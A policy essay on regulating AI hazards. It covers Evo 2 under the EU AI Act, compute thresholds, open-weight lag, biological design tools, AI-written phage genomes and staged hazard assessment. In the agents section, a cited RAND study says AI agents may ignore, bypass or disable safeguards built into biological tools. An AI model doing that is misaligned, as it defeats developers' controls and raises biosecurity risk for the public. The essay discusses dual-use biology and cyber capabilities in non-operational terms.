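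Evo 2 can also learn from examples in its prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. A language model given a few examples of a task and then a new case will often work out what to do without retraining. This ability is much of what makes language models general, and researchers had often attributed it to special properties of human language. Breslow and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, who did not help develop Evo 2, tested whether a genome model could also learn this way.

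One experiment tested Evo 2 and Qwen3 on 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another, for example by flipping every digit or copying the last one across the string. The digits were encoded as DNA letters for Evo 2 and as arbitrary numerals for Qwen3. Each model was given between 1 and 128 worked examples and asked for the answer to a new one. With one example, Evo 2 did worse than always giving the most common answer. With 128, its two larger versions got more than 40% of answers exactly right, while Qwen3-14B got nearly 35%. Evo 2 also improved with more examples on a real genomic task, recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene.

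The Arc Institute's post reports that Evo 2 outperformed Qwen3 models of similar scale. This is true of these tests, but Breslow and colleagues warn that the format may have favoured Evo 2, whose training data consists of long sequences of the same few letters. When they used ordinary zeros and ones instead, Qwen3's scores rose sharply, probably because its training data included such puzzles. Breslow and colleagues present the result as proof that Evo 2 has the ability, but do not claim that it has more of it than Qwen3. An accuracy of 40% on artificial puzzles is also weak evidence that a model can perform a wide range of tasks "competently".

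The Commission's examples suggest that breadth within one field does not count. A music generator can work in many styles, and a game-playing model might master dozens of video games, but the Commission treats both as narrow if they do nothing else. Evo 2 takes in DNA and returns DNA, or a score or internal representation of it, so by the same reasoning it would be narrow too. The comparison is inexact, because finding a disease-causing mutation and composing a chromosome are less alike than two styles of song. Few people do both jobs, and the jobs serve different users. Whether they are "distinct tasks" depends on how finely one divides up biology, which Article 3(63) does not specify.

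On balance, Evo 2 is a generalist within genomics and probably not a general-purpose AI model under the Act. The April draft would have left more room for argument, since the AI Office wrote there that models without text or image output might qualify if their generality was "comparable" to that of models with it. Even by that standard, Evo 2 would be hard to classify as general-purpose, because it cannot answer questions in words, while a language model of similar compute can answer questions on genetics, law, cookery and tax.

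Little would change for Evo 2's developers if it counted as a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Arc Institute would have until August 2027 to comply, because it released the model in February 2025, before the duties took effect. It could probably claim the open-source exemption, since it has published the weights, code and training data under an open-source licence. It would then have to provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, which is already public. It would not have to test whether the model could help someone cause harm, because that duty applies only to models with systemic risk, and Evo 2 used less than a quarter of the compute at which the Act presumes such risk.

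## Does breadth or training compute predict danger?

The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Both thresholds are based on the belief that danger grows with training compute. That belief holds fairly well for the most capable general models in any one year. But compute is a poorer guide to which models are safe to release openly, because developers keep reaching the same capabilities with less of it.

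### Why danger should rise with scale

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They link compute to risk through capability. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting its data, and researchers have found regular patterns, known as scaling laws, in how fast the loss falls. A model with a lower loss usually does better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on it.

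Each link is loose. Some tasks get harder for larger models before they get easier, and risk also depends on who the attackers are and how well society defends itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else joined the two ends:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk (0.51 squared).

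Breadth matters because general training can make a model good at hazardous tasks even if its developer didn't aim for that. A model that learns to predict a large share of the internet learns chemistry along with cooking, and a model that can find bugs in programs has much of what it needs to find security flaws.

### What tests of biology and cyber skills have found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked several of these abilities since 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% in late 2023. Over the same period, they progressed from apprentice-level cyber tasks to some that normally require ten years of human experience, and the length of cyber task they could finish alone doubled roughly every eight months. In biology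 and chemistry, they matched PhD-trained experts on open-ended questions in 2024, and AISI later found that they performed up to 60% better than those experts.

So hazardous skills rose while general skills rose. This is weaker support than it looks, since any two things that improve every year will appear to move together. It is more telling to compare models at one moment. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, did this in July 2026 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. These are some of the scores, in per cent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

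| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser component) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The four models score almost the same on the science questions, so predicting hacking ability from those scores would have put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.8. PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train on it, ranks the models in the same order as ExploitBench. Four models are a small sample, but these results suggest that general ability predicts cyber ability when the general test is hard enough and its answers are private.

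Kimi K3 is a harder case for the proxy. By Moonshot's own figures, it matched the best American models at general command-line work. But it scored 32% on ExploitBench in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. K3 is still not harmless, since it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

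In biology, an open model came closer to the frontier than its general ability would suggest. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test may have been too easy to separate them.

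### How abilities slip below a compute threshold

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of ability. Estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency for language models run from about three to six times a year, with wide uncertainty. If an ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today, the compute needed two years from now would be:

At 3 times a year: 10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

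At 6 times a year: 10²⁵ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Heim and Koessler reply that this is ordinary progress, not evasion, because a developer with a given method cannot cut compute without losing ability. That is true of efficiency gains but not of distillation from a larger model, which a developer can choose to do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways to get a comparable model while staying under a threshold. The small model's compute count excludes the large model's compute, which went into producing the training examples.

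Distillation might also weaken the link between general and hazardous ability. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve K3. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters would have blocked answers about advanced hacking, so K3 could have picked up the general skills without the dangerous ones. This is speculation about an unproven allegation. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, trailing by less on cyber tasks than overall. CAISI matched it overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old, and on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

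Developers and users can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, though fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% to the compute count. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the upper figure exceeds the AI Act's threshold. They nevertheless recommend counting only the main run because re-measuring every modified version would be impractical. This is defensible for a hosted model, but when the weights are open, outsiders can modify the model, and the original count won't reflect their improvements.

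Extra computation at the time of use has a similar effect. Many recent models can work through a problem at length, or try it many times and keep the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could raise a model below a training threshold to the level of models above it. A regulator could count this computation too, but whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on how people use it, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot control. If each of K3's attempts at the network attack had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real defenders would probably notice some of the failures, which the simulation did not penalise. More computation also stops helping at some point, and according to the same paper, a model of GPT-4's level probably could not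 make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount.

Specialised data is the least studied of these routes. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) collects evidence that removing duplicates and poor material from training text lets a smaller training run match a larger one, but that evidence concerns general data. It seems likely that a model trained only on one field would gain more skill in that field per operation. However, scaling laws describe models of one design learning from one kind of data, so they can't be used to compare operations spent on English with operations spent on DNA. Heim and Koessler claim only that compute works as a criterion for general-purpose models, and would leave hazardous low-compute models partly to other regulation.

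Estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, show the combined effect. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
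| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

All three closed models are above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and all three open models are below it. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scores 20 points higher. Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4 with roughly 1/86 of the compute, though the compute figure for Grok 4 is little better than a guess.

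### The 2024 argument and what has happened since

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use training compute as a first filter. Regulators can estimate it before training starts and use it to clear the great majority of models, which are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, without testing each one. Models above the threshold would then be tested for what they can do, and the results would determine the safeguards. Heim and Koessler judged that the EU AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, mostly used compute this way.

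Hooker, a computer scientist, thought training-compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had justified its number, and no model in use at the time had reached the American threshold. Researchers also had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker's main evidence was that small models had begun to beat much larger ones on a public leaderboard. Llama-3 8B outscored Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outscored BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters.

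These examples are weaker evidence about training compute than they seem, because they compare parameter counts, and a smaller model can take more compute to train, as two of the European Commission's reference models show. Epoch AI's figures, most of them published since, support Hooker's point better than the leaderboard could. Hooker has been right about small models catching up and about computation at the time of use.

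Heim and Koessler have also been right that training compute can show which models to examine first. The most dangerous models in AISI's and CAISI's tests are still the newest and most capable closed ones, which a filter for the largest models would have caught. But they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually over an extended period, and within two years open-weight models below the EU's compute threshold had matched closed models well above it.

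Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures. A percentile would stop the number of covered models from growing out of hand, but the cutoff would rise as models improve, so a model restricted in one year could be exempt two years later with exactly the same abilities. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's network does not become less able to do so when a better one appears, so only improved defences would justify the exemption.

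The two sides disagree least about open release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which broadly favours compute thresholds, says that such thresholds should not set the conditions for allowing a risky activity. Publishing a model's weights is a risky activity, and it cannot be undone.

### How long a threshold keeps an ability out of open release

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months. On cyber skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models AISI tested through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

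The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded, from data it describes as imperfect, that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the four-month lag would be nearly eight months. AISI warns against applying its cyber result to other abilities, and nobody has measured the lag in biology as thoroughly.

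These figures describe how quickly open developers catch up. A compute threshold adds delay only if they have to cross it to do so. Suppose a closed developer first reaches some ability with 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's line. If algorithmic efficiency were the only thing changing, open developers could reach the same ability below the line after:

At 3 times a year: log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

At 6 times a year: log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

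The delay has been shorter since 2025. Kimi K2.5 arrived about six and a half months after Grok 4, and efficiency gains of three to six times a year would explain only a two- or threefold saving in that time. The rest of the 86-fold difference must come from distillation, better data, wasteful training at xAI or errors in the estimates, and nobody outside the companies knows how much each contributed. A year or two is therefore an optimistic estimate of the delay for an ability that first appears well above the line, and recent experience suggests several months. There is little delay for an ability that first appears near the line.

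Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would help for a while. It would have covered all three open models in Epoch AI's table, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls that level the most cautious choice, though it may impose unnecessary burdens. At the same rates of progress, models trained below that threshold would match the abilities of DeepSeek-V3.2 within about 10 to 16 months.

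A lag of a few months can still be useful. AISI treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. But an older ability can still do damage when attackers get it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

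### Two kinds of error

A compute threshold can cover large models that pose little danger and miss small ones that pose a lot. The first error is better documented because compute estimates and test scores are enough to show it. GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but publishing its weights now would add very little risk because anyone can already download several models that outperform it. The number of covered models will also grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. The forecast does not assess how dangerous these models will be, but many will be well behind the frontier by then.

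gpt-oss-120b, trained with about half the compute of the EU's threshold, came close to a frontier closed model on laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI concluded, in Zhang's summary, that releasing it could add new biological risk. This is evidence of ability only, and nobody has traced a serious attack to a model that escaped testing because it was below a compute threshold. But better methods, distillation, later enhancement and heavier use all make it more likely that a capable model will fall below the threshold, where no one tests it. For a rule about open release, missing a dangerous model is a more harmful error than restricting a safe one, though it is less well documented.

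The evidence on both errors comes almost entirely from general models. AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI test systems that answer questions, write code and run tools, so their results do not show how much danger a protein or genome model poses at a given amount of training compute.

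## How dangerous can a narrow scientific model be?

Most biological AI tools are far too small to reach a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024. Training compute could be estimated for only a few of them, and those estimates range from about 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks that progress in this field depends more on the quantity and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. If so, lowering a threshold would do little about narrow models, and a regulator worried about them would need to assess what they can do.

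### What the tools are for

A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genomes or organisms. Smith, Rose and colleagues call such tools "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. That description fits most of them, but a few, such as Evo 2, can do many jobs within biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts these as general-purpose AI, although the European Commission's examples suggest they are not.

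Protein engineering and small-molecule design are the two largest categories in Epoch AI's database and together make up nearly half of it. Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and many medicines work by attaching to a protein. Some tools, such as AlphaFold, predict proteins' shapes, while others propose new proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed proteins that attached to their targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than designs from earlier methods. Small-molecule tools do a similar job for conventional drugs.

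Other tools design changes to DNA or design the modified viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Some model the immune system to help with vaccines, while others predict how a pathogen's behaviour will change as it mutates. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

The same abilities might help someone design a toxic protein or molecule, or give a pathogen a more harmful trait. They might also help disguise a dangerous design from the companies that make DNA to order. Chan and colleagues recount an early warning from chemistry in 2022, when researchers turned a drug-discovery model towards toxic molecules and within hours had a computer-generated list of tens of thousands of candidates.

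Few tools are as worrying, though. Chan and colleagues distinguish between several achievements that people tend to confuse. Predicting a protein's shape is easier than designing a protein that works, which is easier than writing a genome that produces a living virus. Even a living virus may be harmless. To cause an outbreak, it would also have to multiply in people, spread between them and get past their immune defences.

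### The Global Risk Index

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools sorts these tools by how much concern they deserve. RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, published it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in September 2025.

Zakaria (2026) explains the method in the RAND Europe presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team found 1,131 tools, 890 by searching the scientific literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 by targeted searches. (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107.) It cut these to 367 that might be at the frontier of their field, and then to 57 chosen to cover a variety of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse. It scored each of the 57 on those abilities and on how mature and available the tool was, and combined the scores.

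| Tier | Tools | Share of the 57 | What the tier means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | High concern, action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Follow up case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

The counts for the top two tiers come from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Several of the Red tools can, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source.

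The 23% is 13 of the 57 tools the team scored, and it chose those 57 because they were among the most advanced. Those 13 are about 1% of the 1,131 tools it found. The true share of worrying tools could be higher, because nobody scored the rest, but the Index is not evidence that a quarter of biological AI is dangerous.

The 61.5% figure can't show that dangerous tools are more open than harmless ones, because availability was part of the score. An open tool was therefore more likely to end up in the Red tier than a closed tool with the same abilities. The same analysis by Chan and colleagues has a more useful finding, that a tool's misuse-relevant abilities did not correlate with how accessible it was. Developers of the more hazardous tools were apparently no more careful about releasing them than other developers. That is a decent argument for a hazard-based rule, because it suggests that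 voluntary restraint is not already limiting access to the more hazardous tools.

A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release would also need its ability score by itself, because release changes the model's availability. An unpublished model that scores low overall because nobody can get it might score much higher a day after release.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index doesn't name the tools it assessed. This avoids giving a shortlist to people looking for dangerous tools, but it also means that developers cannot look up their own models and outside scientists cannot easily dispute a rating.

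RAND calls earlier assessments of this kind "mostly static and descriptive", and the Index will date quickly because most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND is now building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it intends to update continuously. Automated web searches would eventually find new tools, a specialised language model would do a first sort based on their technical descriptions, and experts would review the ones it flagged. The public would see summaries, while trusted governments would get the detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator that would estimate a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans its developer enters. It says the calculator will not work as a safety certificate, which is sensible, since developers would be assessing their own models.

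### How many tools have safeguards

Few biological AI models have safeguards. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, Epoch AI, 2025) reports that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had any, counting measures such as filtering training data, evaluating risks, refusing some requests and controlling access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the figure as 3% of 375 tools. The most capable models, such as AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

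In Epoch AI's newer and larger database, the share with documented safeguards is 3.2%, but that includes the leading chatbots, which can answer questions about biology. Of the chatbots, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the specialised models, or about 17 of nearly 1,200. Epoch AI did not check whether the safeguards worked.

A low share of models with safeguards isn't alarming in itself. A model that predicts how well a pill dissolves needs no safeguard, and most models in the database are probably about as harmless. The number of the Index's 13 Red tools that have safeguards would be much more informative. Outsiders can't work this out, because the Index doesn't publish the tools' names and Epoch AI shares its safeguard data only with people who request it for a legitimate reason.

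The database shows more clearly that a hazard-based rule would fall mostly on universities, which produce the vast majority of the models. Only 2.5% of all models had a documented risk assessment before release, and 60% of those were leading chatbots. A five-person university group has no safety department and would find it hard to follow a rule written with OpenAI in mind.

Published weights may also be a poor measure of how available models are in this field. Only about 23% of the models have published weights, but 46% share their training data and 28% their training code. Withholding the weights of a chatbot that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train prevents almost everyone from obtaining the model. But the smallest biological models take about a day to train on a single graphics processor, by Epoch AI's rough comparison, so anyone with the code and data can reproduce the weights.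 A rule that covered only the weights would miss many tools that are open in practice.

### Viruses written by a model

In August 2026 the journal *Science* published probably the most striking demonstration so far of what a DNA model can produce. Samuel King and colleagues used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They started from a small, well-studied phage that attacks *E. coli*, generated thousands of candidate genomes and tested about 300 in the laboratory. Sixteen produced working viruses.

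Three of the 16 phages outcompeted the natural one, and several infected bacteria that had become resistant to it, according to Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. Doctors hope to use phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But bacteria can become resistant to a phage suddenly and completely, according to BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses*, so researchers need a steady supply of new ones. The full title of that article also states that such research must be done in the open.

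The study went further than earlier AI design, which had mostly produced single proteins or small groups of genes, because a phage genome has to encode more than ten proteins that work together. The model's share of the credit is less certain. A reviewer of the 2025 preprint on PREreview, a site for public peer review, praised the laboratory work but noted that King and colleagues had not compared the model with simpler ways of generating variants. The phage researcher Simon Jackson told the Science Media Centre that half of the working phages had also picked up mutations, which suggests that natural evolution finished some of the designs.

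Clarke thought the paper raised "serious regulatory and safety concerns, to say the very least". The restraint of the scientists involved reassured him, but he saw no guarantee that others would be as careful. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, judged the risk lower than that from ordinary chatbots, because someone has to test each genome in a laboratory and most fail.

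García Ojalvo's argument is sound but limited. A failure rate of 95% would stop most people working alone, but it didn't stop a well-equipped laboratory, which only had to test 300 candidates. His point is stronger for viruses that infect people. Testing phages is easy because their host bacteria grow quickly and the phages cannot harm the researchers. Testing a new human virus would be slower, more dangerous and harder to hide.

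The phage result does not show what Evo 2 could do with human viruses, which its developers had left out of its training data. Bloomfield, a specialist interviewed by Scientific American, urged great caution about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life, and did not think researchers should do so yet without safeguards. Chan and colleagues add that Evo 2's working phages were fairly similar to known ones, but they don't find this reassuring because a design can be harmful without being very new.

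### From a design to a physical threat

A design on a computer can infect someone only after somebody makes the DNA, gets it to work in a living system and grows the result, and each step needs equipment, materials and practice. Most people buy DNA from specialist companies, so Chan and colleagues regard synthesis as a critical control point. But the screening of orders is imperfect. Zakaria describes work by Microsoft researchers in which disguised protein designs generated by AI passed the screening tools then in use. Developers then updated the tools, which now catch some of these designs.

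Laboratory skill may be the bigger obstacle for a beginner. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 153 participants, in which access to mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete a set of laboratory tasks related to virus work, although those with access got slightly further through the intermediate steps. By contrast, a 2026 study covering eight sets of computer-based tasks found that novices with a chatbot were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AI seems to help novices a great deal with computer-based tasks and much less with laboratory work.

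Some researchers think the bench results understate the risk. One later analysis argues that people overstate hands-on skill as a barrier, and that the best current models can guide a user accurately through difficult laboratory work. The AI models in the trial are also more than a year out of date. All of these studies tested chatbots, so they are better evidence of the obstacles that remain after the design stage than of what a specialised design tool adds.

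How much a better design tool matters depends on who has it. Design and production must both succeed, so their chances multiply. As an invented example, suppose a novice has a 10% chance of getting a working design and a 1% chance of making it, while a skilled team has a 50% chance of each. If a new tool raises the chance of a working design to 90% for both, the novice's overall chance rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, and the skilled team's rises from 25% to 45%.

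Novice: 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1% before, 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9% after

Skilled team: 0.50 × 0.50 = 25% before, 0.90 × 0.50 = 45% after

The novice's chance of success rises ninefold, but the novice still almost always fails. The skilled team's chance less than doubles, but it rises by 20 percentage points. Chan and colleagues similarly note, without numbers, that states and well-funded groups may get less relative help from AI but that modest improvements could matter more in their hands. So the physical obstacles are a strong reply to fears about amateurs with a protein model, but a weaker reply to fears about competent laboratories, of which there are many fewer.

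The evidence so far supports the sceptics. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reported no known case in which anyone had used a biological AI tool to cause real harm. It recommended studying the whole chain from design to release and comparing the results with what people could already do. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. But published work is an incomplete guide, because the most relevant experiments could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and governments classify much of what they know.

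Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI-enabled biological weapons, took a similar view in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026). She said biology was progressing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Her report still recommends nine countermeasures. She worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about those of drug companies, which are mostly proprietary already. She accepts that restricting open tools and data could slow science, and would rather build large new datasets for curing disease while limiting access to the parts most open to misuse.

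### When a general agent runs the narrow tool

Specialised tools are hard to use, which has long given some accidental protection against misuse. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) drew an influential distinction on this basis between language models, which he argued would mostly lower the barriers for people without expertise, and biological design tools, which would expand what sophisticated actors could do. He also warned that combining the two could increase the worst possible harm and make it widely accessible.

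AI agents are starting to provide that combination. An agent is a general model set up to plan a task, run software and act on the results with little supervision. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief published in July by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, lists what a person needs to know to use an advanced biological tool. Users often have to choose the right tool, run it from a command line, format the input, write scripts, interpret technical output and feed it into the next tool. An agent can help with all of these tasks. It doesn't have to discover any new biology, only make existing tools usable by people who could not have used them before.

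The Frontier Model Forum cites a June 2026 RAND study showing that agents could already do the early parts of this, choosing and operating several biological tools. A second RAND study, from July, suggested that barriers developers build into the tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) measured the practical skills involved. It gave eight general models, running as agents, three molecular biology tasks that require both biological knowledge and programming, including writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks without AI help. Their average score was between 0.20 and 0.33 out of 1, depending on the task. Liu and colleagues report that all the agents beat the median expert on all three tasks. They then ran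 the robot task physically, using an older OpenAI model, and the DNA was assembled correctly in all three attempts.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents. Between nine and 13 experts attempted each task, with a five-hour limit, and some of their mistakes were programming errors that a biologist's colleague would normally catch. In the robot experiment, a person set up the equipment and passed error messages back to the model. Three of the agents refused the most sensitive task every time, so they have no meaningful score on it. None of the tasks required a protein or genome model, so ABC-Bench is indirect evidence about narrow models. It shows that agents can handle specialised software and laboratory machines, and running a published protein model takes similar skills.

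Several of the closed models refused the most sensitive task, while the two open-weight models seldom refused anything. This difference matters for open release because a company can stop an agent it hosts from operating a dangerous tool, but doing so protects the public only if no open-weight agent can operate the tool equally well. Open-weight agents are a few months behind the closed ones on most measures, so this protection exists now but probably won't last long.

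A narrow model's hazard therefore depends partly on general models that its developer did not build and may never have heard of. The weights of a genome model published in 2025 have not changed since, but the number of people who can use them effectively has probably grown and will keep growing. An assessment that was accurate at release can be wrong two years later. A careful assessor would have to test the tool together with the best available AI agent and then allow for better agents in the future. The Frontier Model Forum recommends part of this when it asks for evaluations of agents and biological tools in combination.

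The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on how much easier chat interfaces make these tools to use, and called the effect on overall risk unclear. Making a tool easier to run doesn't make the laboratory work that follows any easier, so in the invented numbers above, an agent that only helps with design leaves the novice at 0.9%. The change would be larger if agents also made the laboratory work easier, through robots or laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

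General models are also starting to do the work of narrow tools. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attached to 14 targets, and Axios reported that the company had not made protein design generally available in its most capable model. The Frontier Model Forum expects that agents may be able to approximate restricted tools using published papers and open software, and to help users restore abilities that a developer had deliberately left out. If so, holding back a narrow model would delay access to its abilities by less than it does now, and a general model that can replace it would deserve the same scrutiny.

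## How can a model's hazard be measured before release?

Nobody can observe the harm a model would do before its release, so an assessor has to estimate it from tests. A careful assessment has six steps:

1. Describe who might misuse the model and what harm they could do.
2. Name the ability they would need and do not have.
3. Choose a test of that ability.
4. Estimate how well the model could do on the test once someone had removed its safeguards and tried to improve it.
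5. Compare the result with what people can already get elsewhere.
6. Decide against a threshold set before anyone saw the results.

Skipping an early step makes the later ones hard to interpret. A high score on a virology quiz is worrying if the likely attacker is a beginner, but much less so if the attacker is a trained virologist who already knows the answers.

### Describing the attacker

Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has tiers, so that two laboratories can test against the same hypothetical attacker.

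Most developers describe attackers much more vaguely. Zhang surveyed the safety policies that 12 companies had published by April 2026. One of the most specific, the start-up Magic's cyber policy, describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term, and those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major open-weight developers, have published little of this kind of information, although open-weight developers have the least control over how their models are used after release.

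An assessor needs to specify how much time and money an attacker has, because the measured hazard depends on them. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing some attack each time it tries. An attacker with the time and money for five attempts succeeds about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵), and one with enough for 100 attempts succeeds about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

Open release makes the likely attacker harder to describe, because one person can modify a model and another can misuse it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who only run what they download, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups that can retrain a model. All four groups can download a published model, and ordinary users can also download versions that the others have altered. A realistic attacker using an open-weight model may therefore be a beginner in biology who has a version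 modified by an expert.

### Five forms of hazard criterion

A hazard criterion can take several forms, and they make very different demands on the assessor.

| Form | Example | What the assessor has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| List of fields | The model designs proteins or genomes | What data and tasks the developer built it for |
| Described capability | The model can quickly do hacking work that takes an expert team a month | Whether the model can do this in real conditions |
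| Score | The model beats most experts at spotting laboratory errors | The highest score anyone could get out of it |
| Measured help | Beginners with the model succeed far more often than beginners without it | Results from a controlled trial with people |
| Size of harm | The model could help someone kill 1,000 people | The chance of every step between the model and the deaths |

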